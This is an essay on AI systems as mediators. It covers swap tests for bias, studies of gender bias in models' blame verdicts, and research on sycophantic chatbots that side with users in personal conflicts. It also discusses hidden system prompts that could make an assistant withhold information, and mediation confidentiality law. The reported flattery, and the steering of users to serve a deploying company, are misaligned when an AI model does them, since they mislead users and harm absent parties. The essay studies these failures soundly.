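A tester can check an AI system's impartiality without relying on appearances, by giving it the same dispute twice, changing one feature that should make no difference, and comparing the results. This is rarely possible with a human mediator, who would remember Ana and Ben from the first time. Researchers could give matched versions of the dispute to two groups of mediators, but they would learn how mediators behave on average and little about the one Ana hired.

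Suppose the tester asks what share of the £900 should go to Ana, using two versions that differ only in whether Ana's or Ben's name and account come first. The system awards Ana an average of 58% (£522) when she comes first and 50% (£450) when she comes second. The order effect is 8 percentage points, or £72.

The tester has to compare the same person's share in both versions. Comparing Ana's share when she is first with Ben's share when he is first would mix the order effect with the strength of their cases. The tester also has to run each version several times, because a model can answer an identical text differently each time. If the answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, five runs of each version give a standard error of √(10²/5 + 10²/5), or about 6.3 points, for the gap between the two averages, so a gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance. With 50 runs of each, the standard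 error falls to 2 points, and the same gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Averaging over many disputes can hide order effects. If a system favors the first speaker by 8 points in half of the disputes and the second speaker by 8 in the rest, the average order effect is zero, even though every result depends on who speaks first. Testers should therefore report the average size of the gap, ignoring which speaker it favors, as well as the average that takes direction into account.

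Order effects are fairly easy to correct. Before suggesting anything, the system could run the dispute twice, with a different party's account first each time, and offer the average (54%, or £486), or decline to name a figure if the two results are far apart. No human mediator can do this, because a mediation usually has to start with one person's account. One mediator interviewed for a 2026 study said that the person who brought the complaint goes first.

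The same method works for gender, names or dialect, though these are harder to swap without changing something else. Changing Ana to Andrew is simple, but rewriting Ben's messages in another dialect may also change how angry or educated he sounds, so someone who speaks both dialects should check that the content is unchanged.

### Measured biases in judging conflicts

The largest recent test of this kind, *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026), varied gender in 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers rewrote each post in four versions, with a man or a woman as the poster and a man or a woman as the other person, and had four models judge whether the poster was at fault. They needed all four versions because swapping both people's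 genders at once can't show whose gender mattered.

The models' verdicts changed in 5.2% to 19.1% of the paired comparisons, and 64% to 73% of those changes favored women. Making the poster a woman lowered her odds of being blamed by 9% to 52%. Making the other person a woman had a larger effect, multiplying the poster's odds of being blamed by 2.7 to 9.2. In one example, the poster refused to move near a partner's university because the degree didn't seem worth the rent and debt. All four models found a man not to blame for refusing his boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was his girlfriend.

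The overall shift in verdicts is smaller than the multipliers suggest. They describe the odds for a given post, and most posts produce such a clear verdict that even a large change in the odds doesn't alter it. Changes that favored women outnumbered those that favored men by 1.7% to 5.2% of comparisons. This net figure is more reliable than the total number of changes, some of which are probably random. When GPT-5 mini, one of the four models, judged the same text repeatedly, 7% to 10% of its verdicts differed from its usual one.

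Swapping genders can also turn a mixed couple into a same-sex couple, which might explain the result. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were not about romantic partners, and the effect of the other person's gender remained in all four models, at roughly two to four times the odds. Ana and Ben belong to this group, so if Ben told one of these models about Ana, he would have a slightly lower chance of a favorable verdict than if his flatmate were a man.

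These verdicts were based on one person's account, and a model that hears from both sides might do better. But the researchers kept only posts on which at least 70% of the forum's users had agreed. The quarrels people take to mediation are more evenly balanced, so a small bias is more likely to decide the result.

*Harsher on Male?* (2026) reports similar findings from a comparison of models' responses to matched conflicts with a man or a woman as the actor. The wording was more punitive and directive for men and more therapeutic for women. The gaps were wider in larger models, and models that reason step by step did not consistently reduce them, so a more capable system would not necessarily be less biased. A test that compares only the sums recommended could miss this bias, because an AI system might recommend the same £750 in both versions while telling Ben to take responsibility and Ana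 to look after herself.

*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested six model families on 550 sentences, each in 27 variants, and found that changing only gender and pronoun shifted the moral judgments. A tester who writes "Ana kept the deposit" may therefore get a different result than Ana would by typing "I kept the deposit". The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Jin and colleagues in which a model could appear neutral or biased depending on whether it chose from a list or answered freely, so the test should use the format that Ana and Ben will see.

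Sharma and colleagues report that Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) found that models' verdicts on posts from the same forum also changed when the posts were translated.

A first name can suggest age and race as well as gender. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models to fill blanks in sentences by choosing between pairs of first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were less stereotypically male, older, more popular and whiter. The study didn't involve disputes, so it can't show that someone named Aisha would get less of her deposit back than someone named Anna. But a tester should use many names for each group, because swapping Ana for Ben changes several of these traits at once.

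### Biases that an exchange misses

A system that always awards 50% passes every exchange test, because its award doesn't depend on the photograph, the texts or anything else. Passing shows only that the exchanged feature made no difference. The tester also needs disputes with a clear right answer, to check that the award changes when the evidence changes.

Biases towards a style of writing are harder to catch. Suppose Ana writes four hundred well-ordered words with dates, Ben, whose English is shaky, sends three short messages, and the AI favors Ana's account because it is more fluent. If a tester swaps the names, the fluent account still wins. The test correctly shows no bias towards Ana, but it misses that Ben lost because of how he writes. To detect that, the tester would have to rewrite Ben's messages in fluent English without adding any facts and see whether his share goes up. Favoring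 the more fluent party would count as bias under the 2005 Model Standards, since fluency is part of a party's performance at the mediation.

The same applies to a culture's idea of a good apology. An AI system may have learned that a proper apology is prompt, explicit and in the first person. Ben might come from a family where people show regret by quietly fixing what they broke, and a speech would seem insincere. If he sands down the worktop and says nothing, the system may conclude that he hasn't apologized. Swapping Ben's name or nationality would not reveal this bias, because it favors a kind of behavior. The tester would have to swap the apologies and ask people from both backgrounds whether each is adequate.

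The cross-cultural benchmark *CC-Mediation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) might seem to fill this gap. It uses 1,661 dialogues, generated by GPT-4o-mini, in which speakers from two countries argue over a cultural value. In one, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbor. The researchers asked six models when a mediator should step in and what to say.

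The models were bad at timing their interventions. With six possible turns to choose from, they picked the right one between 11.3% and 35.8% of the time, against about 16.7% for random guessing. Five of the six mostly chose an early turn regardless of where the conflict began, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made all but one less accurate. Poor timing can affect impartiality, since a mediator who steps in on schedule will interrupt whoever happens to be talking. The problem may be simple to fix, as three of the models exceeded 91% accuracy after extra training on the benchmark's own dialogues. The six models, which included Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

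CC-Mediation doesn't measure favoritism, however. It scores the mediator by how far one speaker moves along a six-stage scale of intercultural sensitivity, from failing to notice cultural differences to being comfortable in several cultures. A model could score well by pressing only Ryan to change, and never Mia. An impartiality test could use the same dialogues, swap the speakers' countries and check whether the model still presses the same speaker. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that writing every dialogue in English hides the advantage a more fluent party can have in mediation.

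### Who pays and who gives the instructions

Even a system that passed all these tests might have a conflict of interest. A human mediator has one when her relationship with the people or the subject of the dispute could reasonably make someone question her impartiality. The 2005 Model Standards require her to look for such conflicts and disclose them. She may then continue if everyone agrees, but she must step down, whatever the parties want, if the conflict could reasonably be seen as undermining the integrity of the mediation. The family standards also require a signed waiver.

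An AI system can't reliably make these disclosures itself because it may lack information about how its provider earns money, what its training rewarded or who else uses the conversation. The company that runs it has this information, so the company must look for conflicts, disclose them and make sure that any disclosure the system delivers is true.

Payment is a manageable problem. The 2005 Model Standards let one party pay more than the other, provided this doesn't affect how the mediator behaves, so Ana could pay for the subscription while Ben uses it free. An exchange test can also check whether payment affects the AI, by making Ben the subscriber and seeing whether the suggested terms change. Commissions are more troubling because the family standards prohibit mediators from taking fees for referrals. That rule would exclude a mediation chatbot that earned money by sending Ben to a particular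 lawyer.

Ana's history with the system may matter more than her subscription. If she has complained to it about Ben for three months and it retains those chats, it will begin the mediation with only her side of the dispute. The Family Mediation Council bars mediators from any case in which they have acquired relevant information privately or in another professional role, even if the parties consent. A human mediator can't forget what Ana told her, but software can start a new session without access to Ana's earlier chats. Providers should make this the default when a second person joins, and should let that person verify it.

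An AI mediator's instructions can also bias it. A company that builds a product on a language model normally gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't usually see. Ana's letting agent could offer tenants a free "neutral" assistant and instruct it not to mention deposit protection rules. The assistant might treat Ana and Ben equally and still keep information they need from both of them. Swapping their names wouldn't reveal this bias, because it favors the agent. Publishing the instructions would help, and so would having outsiders test the assistant on the same disputes with and without them.

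### What an employer's AI owes an employee

This problem is worst at work, where one company may buy the system, write its instructions and be a party to the dispute. Ombuds standards show how much independence people expect from a human in the system's position. Under the International Ombuds Association's current standards, an ombuds is independent in appearance, purpose, practice and decision-making, and neither gains nor loses from the outcome. She reports to the highest authority possible, chooses her own staff, manages her own budget, and alone decides whether and how to take up a concern.

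An ordinary workplace chatbot has almost none of an ombuds's independence. Suppose the human resources department has instructed it to "encourage informal resolution", and an employee tells it that her manager keeps passing her over. Its advice may sound kind and even be good, but the company saves money if she never files a formal complaint, and she can't tell whether the chatbot would have given the same advice without the instruction. An ombuds could object to such an order from her employer by citing the charter that the standards require her program to have, but the chatbot will probably just follow it.

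A company could make its system more independent by having an outside body control the instructions and budget, with a charter that stops managers from changing either. Without that, the company shouldn't call the system an ombuds. The chatbot should still tell the employee at the start that the company runs it and sets its instructions, and where she can find someone who doesn't answer to the company, such as a union representative or an outside lawyer. It should also explain the formal complaint procedure if she asks, even if the company would rather it didn't.

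### Whose priorities an AI agent should follow

Mediators also have to balance several loyalties. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026), a paper for that year's FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, draws on interviews with 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. They had an average of 13.6 years of experience, mostly with workplace, family and business disputes. The researchers took three hard cases from the interviews, designed hypothetical AI agents to help the mediator in each, and worked out how the designs could fail.

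In one case, a school mediator named Caleb was dealing with violence between Central American and Armenian students. He brought in a junior colleague, Jose, who shared a language and background with the Central Americans. Jose slipped into using slang with them and then began scolding them, and the Armenian students withdrew. The researchers imagined an agent that would hold both mediators to an agreed plan and privately alert them when they strayed from it. But Caleb cared most about strict impartiality and Jose about rapport, which the slang may have helped to build, so an agent that enforced the plan would favor Caleb's priority over Jose's.

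Another case involved a lawyer who made extreme demands for show. The imagined agent would chart each side's position and the ground between them. Plotting the lawyer's demand like any other would make a bluff look like a serious constraint, so treating every stated position equally can reward whoever exaggerates most. But if the mediator removed the demand from the chart, he would visibly be taking sides.

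Garcia Ayala and colleagues call this the "prioritization challenge". An agent has to decide whose values come first among the lead mediator, the co-mediator, the parties, the host institution and the paying client. Garcia Ayala and colleagues conclude that any choice will fail at least one of these, and they expect commercial incentives to influence it. An agent priced per agreement may favor quick settlements and whoever can decide fastest, while an agent rated by mediators may learn to agree with them.

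Nobody has built or tested these agents, so the failures are predictions. The conclusion is also too strong as a general rule, since in many disputes the mediator, the institution and the client all want whatever the parties freely agree to. When one of them wants something else, the standards on self-determination already put the parties ahead of the host and the client. Conflicts between the parties are the hard case, because an impartial agent isn't allowed to rank Ana above Ben and may have no way to help one without disappointing the other.

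Some of the mediators hoped that an AI system could be useful because it would seem neutral. Sophie, who mediates divorces, said that she can't tell people they are overestimating their chances, but "AI can do that". If she chooses the system and shows a couple its prediction, though, she is still influencing them, and under the British family code she could hardly avoid the limit on predictions by having software make them. Another mediator, Lina, described a case in which an AI system suggested a settlement figure, and the negotiation became anchored to it and stalled.

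The researchers suggest giving agents narrower jobs, such as answering a mediator's question about what would happen if one party refused the terms. The agent would then have fewer decisions to make about whose priorities to follow. For Ana and Ben, who have no mediator, a narrower job could mean that the system answers the same questions for both, shows each the answers the other received, and suggests a figure only if both ask.

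## When only one party is talking to the AI

More commonly, Ana talks to the AI alone and Ben doesn't know. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice.

Suppose Ana opens a chatbot just after her flatmate Ben has asked for his £900 deposit back. She writes that he kept her awake for months, burnt the worktop and now wants the whole deposit back, and she asks whether she is wrong to keep it. She believes everything she has written, but she leaves out that Ben says the burn was there when he moved in, and that she has already spent the money.

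### Whether a mediator's duties apply

A mediator owes her duties to people who have agreed to mediate, and Ben hasn't. Many people properly help only one side of a quarrel. Ana's sister doesn't wrong Ben by listening to Ana without asking for his side, and neither does a lawyer or therapist who works only for Ana. If a chatbot owed Ben impartiality, it might have to refuse to help Ana write a firm letter about the worktop, even though she has every right to send one.

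The opposing argument begins with the risk that people will take the answer as impartial. Ana asked the chatbot to tell her whether she was wrong, not to take her side. If it replies that she is being more than fair, she may well hear the verdict of someone with no stake in the matter. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described a model as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only echoing their own views. Steven Buchwald, who manages a counseling practice in Manhattan, warns in *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* that chatbots can sound authoritative without knowing a relationship's full history or both partners' views. The answer also affects Ben, who may lose his deposit. If Ana reads it out to him, he faces what psychotherapists in the same article call a two-against-one dynamic.

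Ben is affected by the sister's advice and the lawyer's letter, yet neither of them owes him impartiality, so being affected can't be enough to create that duty. The argument for impartiality depends on Ana taking the chatbot's answer as a fair verdict. The American Bar Association's ethics committee relied on the same trust when it barred lawyer-mediators from bluffing. A chatbot that tells Ana who is right is therefore acting as a neutral and should meet a neutral's standard, which it can't do after hearing only one account. If she asks it to set out her best case for keeping the money, it is openly helping her, and the objection mostly no longer applies.

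Helping one side doesn't excuse flattery, though. A lawyer who told Ana her claim was strong just because she wanted to hear it would be serving her badly, and she might not find out until she was in court. Most of what fairness to Ben requires here also helps Ana.

Ana's and Ben's interests conflict when Ana could gain by treating Ben badly. Ben is short of money and has little in writing, so Ana might get away with keeping all £900 whatever the truth about the worktop. An adviser who cared only about her money would tell her so. The best human model for a chatbot in this position is probably the ombuds, who must be fair to absent people as well as to the visitor. The chatbot can help Ana work out what to do, but it shouldn't pretend to judge Ben or treat his losses as irrelevant.

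### What a statement of role can settle

A chatbot could state its role at the start, as a mediator does. It could tell Ana in one sentence that it has heard only her side, can help her think and write, and can't say who is right. This would do much to keep users from mistaking an adviser for a judge.

The warning would help Ben less, because he doesn't see it. If Ana sends him a screenshot of the paragraph that favors her, the warning may well be missing.

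The statement may also do little to weaken the answer's influence on Ana. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave people the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI system had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but the replies influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much. "I have heard only one side" might work better than a label naming the writer because it gives a reason for doubt, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

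The chatbot also has to act as it said it would. If it tells Ana that it can't judge Ben, it shouldn't call him manipulative two messages later.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. One aim of the October 2025 version was to prevent "serious harm to users or others" (OpenAI, 2025). A year later the company regrouped its guidance under five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care. Care covers Ben because, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

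But faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and Ana is the human giving instructions here. OpenAI explained earlier in 2026, in *our approach to the model spec*, that it doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a chain of command running from OpenAI through developers to users, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that users and developers can change most of the rules, with firm limits only where people need protection. Some of the consideration Ben gets is therefore a default setting that the person he is quarreling with may be able to change.

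One of the model's stronger defaults is to approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a perspective, and it should not infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear. If Ana asks for the best case for keeping the deposit, it can write one, but if she asks whether she is wrong, it should not assume she wants to hear that she isn't.

The Spec also indirectly protects people outside the conversation by letting the model prompt the user to reconsider. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has made. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach the model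 little about hard cases. A quarrel is a hard case when the model has heard only one plausible account of it.

Anthropic's guidance is more specific about quarrels than OpenAI's, which names the people affected but says little about a case like Ben's. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) says that its model Claude should not give overconfident verdicts on an incomplete or one-sided account, for example by agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. It also acknowledges that endorsing one person's version can create or worsen a rift. But its main reason is the user's long-term wellbeing, so in this case it argues mainly from Ana's interests, and Ben benefits mostly as a side effect.

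### How often chatbots side with the user

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and validate its user more than the facts warrant. Cheng and colleagues studied a form that is hard to detect by checking facts. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers that she did what was right for her, it has flattered her by disagreeing with her.

The researchers tested 11 models, four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven with downloadable weights from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. For each reply that took a clear position, they recorded whether it endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48% higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users judge personal conflicts, all by people the forum had found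 to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as lying about having sent a document or faking a supervisor's signature.

Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure makes most sense as an average gap in percentage points, because the forum had endorsed none of the 2,000 posters and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero.

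Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how this affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which the forum had blamed the person who posted but GPT-4o had not, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical model over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored with the sycophantic version than with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

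| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologizing, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behavior. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the closest to what Ana is doing, but even there people felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair. A warm tone did not significantly change either result, so making a chatbot sound less warm would probably not help. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

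People also rated the sycophantic version's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, reported 6% to 9% more trust in the model, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. A company that trains its model on users' ratings will therefore tend to reward the behavior that makes Ana less willing to talk to Ben.

The proposed explanation is that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention or consider the other person's point of view. A reply to Ana that dwells on her lost sleep doesn't prompt her to wonder what Ben remembers about the worktop. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from an exploratory analysis. To test it properly, researchers would have to write replies that endorse the user but also describe the other person's view, then see whether the effect shrinks.

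### Comparing flattery with a neutral answer

A more serious weakness, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler. The researchers left out a neutral condition because they found that participants often read "neutral" replies as quiet agreement, but the problem remains. The experiments also measured what people intended just after the conversation, not whether anyone apologized.

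*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a further experiment, with 1,099 participants, that did use a neutral AI. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less. Cheng and Lee, two of the co-authors, were also on the team whose result this experiment qualifies.

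Both findings could be true, since Ana could become surer of her right to the money without thinking any worse of Ben. But the null result counts against the idea that sycophancy works by making people consider the other person less. There is good evidence that people told they were right are less conciliatory than people told they were wrong. It is much less clear how they compare with people given an even-handed answer, which is what a mediator would give Ana.

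### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues mainly wanted to know how repeated conversations with an AI affect people's close relationships. In their longest experiment, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, each 7 to 20 turns long. The researchers wrote 16 topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

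All three AI versions ran on GPT-4o with different instructions. The model tended to side with the user even without being told to agree, so the neutral version needed an extra step in which the model removed validating language from its first draft.

People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the group that used the sycophantic AI than in the group that used the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people. The most likely explanation is that participants were comparing people with the AI. The neutral group felt that people understood them better than the AI did by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the difference was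 only 0.13.

These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Of the experiment's four primary outcomes, only the preference for friends and family changed significantly. The sycophantic AI did not alter how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, or how favorably they rated themselves. Social satisfaction, which dropped, was an exploratory measure. About 16% of those assigned to an AI didn't complete all 12 sessions, though dropout did not differ significantly between the three versions. The results give some reason to worry about months of use, but they don't show that sycophantic AI breaks up friendships.

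A shorter experiment with 592 people is closer to Ana's situation. After one conversation with the sycophantic AI, participants expected that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them, and they felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. That person was a confidant, not an opponent in a quarrel, but if the same holds for opponents, Ana may close the chat feeling that she has dealt with the deposit when she hasn't yet spoken to Ben.

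Letting users choose the style would probably not solve this. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one as the version they most wanted to continue with. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### What developers changed in 2026

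To measure sycophancy in real conversations, Anthropic sampled a million Claude chats from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Of these, 12% were about relationships. An automatic grader found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the 38,000 chats overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. In those cases, Claude had often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

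Pressure from users was part of the cause. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship chats, against an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of chats with pushback and 9% of those without. If Claude tells Ana that Ben may have a point about the worktop, and she replies with six more paragraphs about Ben's gaming, Claude has more reasons to agree with her but no new information from Ben.

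Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship scenarios for training. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of the model graded them against Claude's constitution, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants Claude to have. The company then tested new models on real conversations, shared by users through its feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue from the sycophantic replies as if it had written them, which makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and the rate also fell in other areas.

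Many things change between one model and the next, so Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much of the drop came from the new training data. A Claude model also did the grading, and it graded how Claude treats the user, based on whether Claude pushes back, holds its position, praises in proportion and speaks frankly. A model could do well on all four and still be wrong about Ben. To measure fairness to the absent person, a developer could write the same quarrel from both sides, give each account to the model in a separate chat, and count how often it tells both people they are right.

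OpenAI changed its rules in October but published no comparable figures at the time. Newsroom America reports that the company admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and that it is exploring new training methods and will share results later.

### How a mediator would hear Ana's side

A mediator also meets Ana alone, at intake and again in caucus, and at first hears the same one-sided story. The mediator doesn't cross-examine Ana or tell her to calm down. She might say that months of broken sleep sound exhausting, which acknowledges what it was like for Ana without agreeing that Ben was inconsiderate.

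The mediator then asks Ana when she first noticed the burn, whether she has a photograph from before Ben moved in, what Ben would say if he were present, and what she would do if he sued. Ana may admit that the money is gone, which changes the problem. The mediator gives no view on who is right and tells Ana that Ben will have the same chance to talk.

A chatbot can do nearly all of this. Buchwald recommends that people use one this way, to ask what they might be missing and how to express their feelings without assuming the other person's motives. Like a mediator, the chatbot should be careful with questions about the other person's view if the user seems afraid of that person. But these questions are good ones for an ordinary quarrel between flatmates, and they leave Ana free to decide what to do.

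Unlike the mediator, the chatbot doesn't hear from Ben. If Ana's story leaves the mediator too sympathetic to her, she can correct her impression when she hears Ben's an hour later. The chatbot will hear from Ana again tomorrow, and perhaps every night for a month. It therefore has to be more cautious than the mediator about accepting her account, and look for ways to get her talking to Ben. It could offer to draft a message asking him what he remembers about the worktop, instead of one accusing him of burning it. If she asks again whether she is wrong to keep the £900, it can tell her that the answer depends partly on when the burn appeared, and that Ben may have a photograph.

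## Confidentiality: promises, legal privilege and secrets told in private sessions

In the mediation over the flat, Ana told the mediator privately that she had already spent Ben's deposit. A mutual friend might like to know this, and so might Ben, or a judge if Ben sues. The mediator's promise of confidentiality keeps it from the friend, and privilege, a legal right to keep a communication out of evidence, keeps it from the judge. The mediator also keeps what each party says in a private session, or caucus, secret from the other, so Ben doesn't learn it either. An AI intermediary can provide one of these protections and fail at another. For instance, it might tell outsiders nothing but propose terms that let Ben work out Ana's position.

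### Why mediators keep secrets

Under the 2005 Model Standards, a mediator must keep everything she learns in a mediation confidential unless the parties agree otherwise or the law requires her to disclose it. People say less when they expect gossip, and without a promise of confidentiality Ana probably wouldn't have admitted that the money was gone. If the mediator breaks that promise, Ana can sue her. But the promise doesn't entitle the mediator to refuse a subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

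This gap is the main reason for the Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that the Uniform Law Commission drafted with an American Bar Association committee for US states to adopt. According to the drafters' notes, as printed by the Maine Legislature, people speak frankly only if they know that nobody can later use their words against them in court, and promises and contracts are "unavailing" against compelled evidence. Privilege also protects the mediator's reputation, because a tenant might doubt the impartiality of a mediator who had testified against another tenant.

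Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Adopting the Connecticut Uniform Mediation Act* (2025), a bill that follows the model wording, Ana or Ben can refuse to disclose what anyone said in the mediation, and can stop anybody else from disclosing it in a legal proceeding. The mediator can refuse to testify and block evidence of her own statements. Both parties must expressly waive this privilege before either can use those statements.

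The privilege has limits that might surprise Ana. Ben can still show a court his dated photograph of the worktop, since evidence doesn't become inadmissible just because someone used it in a mediation. The privilege also doesn't stop him from telling his friends that she is broke, because it applies only to legal proceedings. Under the bill, confidentiality outside those proceedings depends on what the parties have agreed or on other law.

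Caucus secrecy has the more practical purpose of helping the mediator see whether a deal is possible. She can see this only if Ana and Ben each tell her how far they would go, and neither will do that if the other will learn the figure. The 2005 Model Standards forbid her to pass on what she heard in private "directly or indirectly" without consent. The word "indirectly" is important for software because a proposal can reveal a figure without stating it.

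All these protections have exceptions. The Connecticut bill removes the privilege from threats of bodily injury and from statements that someone deliberately used to plan or hide a crime. The privilege also doesn't apply in most abuse or neglect cases that involve a child or adult protective agency, and the bill lets a mediator report evidence of abuse or neglect to the agency. Other laws oblige some professionals to report child abuse. A judge can also admit mediation evidence in a criminal case, or in a dispute over whether the settlement is valid, but only after holding a private hearing and finding that the need for the evidence substantially outweighs the interest in confidentiality.

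A human mediator explains the exceptions to confidentiality at intake. An AI intermediary can do that too, but its provider also has to decide in advance which messages the system will flag, who will read them, and what that person will do about a threat.

### Whether the privilege covers software

The Uniform Mediation Act defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation". It defines "person" more broadly, to include companies and other legal entities, so "individual" evidently means a human being. The Act defines mediation as a process in which a mediator helps the parties reach an agreement, and the privilege covers only statements made in a mediation or for the purposes of one. If software alone ran the talks between Ana and Ben, there would be no mediator and therefore no mediation, and the privilege would not cover anything that Ana, Ben or the software said.

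The Act also applies to mediation provided by a "person that holds itself out as providing mediation", but that clause only determines which mediations the Act covers. A mediation still needs a mediator, so a provider can't rely on the clause merely by arguing that a company is a person. The provider has a better argument if one of its employees conducts the mediation through the software, because the Act requires no special qualification and the drafters' notes say that the word "conducts" expresses no preference about how to mediate. This argument is plausible if the employee follows the conversation and can step in, but weak if she only wrote the instructions for a system that handles millions of disputes.

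A court might also consider the Act's purpose, since Ana needs to speak freely whether or not the mediator is human. But courts tend to read privileges narrowly because privileges keep out relevant evidence, and the word "individual" is hard to read as including an AI. As of early December 2026, no statute, reported case or scholarly article appears to settle the question. Legislators have had chances to change the wording. LegalFix's *Uniform Mediation Act* shows that Illinois has used it since 2004, and the Connecticut bill repeated it in April 2025, when chatbots were already common.

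Ana has a better chance of protection if she uses a chatbot to prepare for a session with a human mediator. The Act covers statements made for the purpose of taking part in a mediation, which, according to the drafters' notes, include a memorandum that a party writes specifically for the mediation. But the notes also describe someone who tries to keep a call to an acquaintance about the dispute out of court by claiming it was really an inquiry about mediation. Most of Ana's late-night messages about Ben would look more like that call than like a memorandum.

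When a human mediator uses AI, the privilege exists but could be lost. Kelly (2026), in *Does a Mediator Blow Privilege By Using AI?*, warns that a judge might find that a mediator waived the privilege by typing a case into a public chatbot, especially if the terms of service let the company review, train on or disclose what she typed. The Act's text seems to rule this out, because it requires an express waiver by all parties. But Kelly, who helped shape the Act, reports that courts have regularly found waiver by conduct under privilege-based protections. He considers California safer in civil cases because its law excludes mediation communications from evidence for public policy reasons, so there is no privilege to waive by sharing them. He thinks California law would protect a timeline prepared for a mediation even if a program had produced it.

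Ana and Ben live in Britain, where the Act doesn't apply. Courts in England and Wales generally refuse to hear evidence of genuine settlement talks, with or without a mediator, and mediation agreements usually add a duty of confidentiality. Solicitors Journal's *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice* points out that a party could breach confidentiality by entering the settlement terms into an AI tool. American courts also limit the use of settlement offers as evidence, so talks run by software there would have some protection, but much less than the mediation privilege provides.

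### *United States v. Heppner* and later rulings

Several American courts have ruled on the related question of whether people who discuss their own legal cases with a chatbot can keep those conversations from their opponents. The best-known case concerns Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home in November 2025, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. He had used Claude to outline a possible defense after learning that he was a target of the investigation, and he later shared the results with his lawyers, who had not asked him to do any of this.

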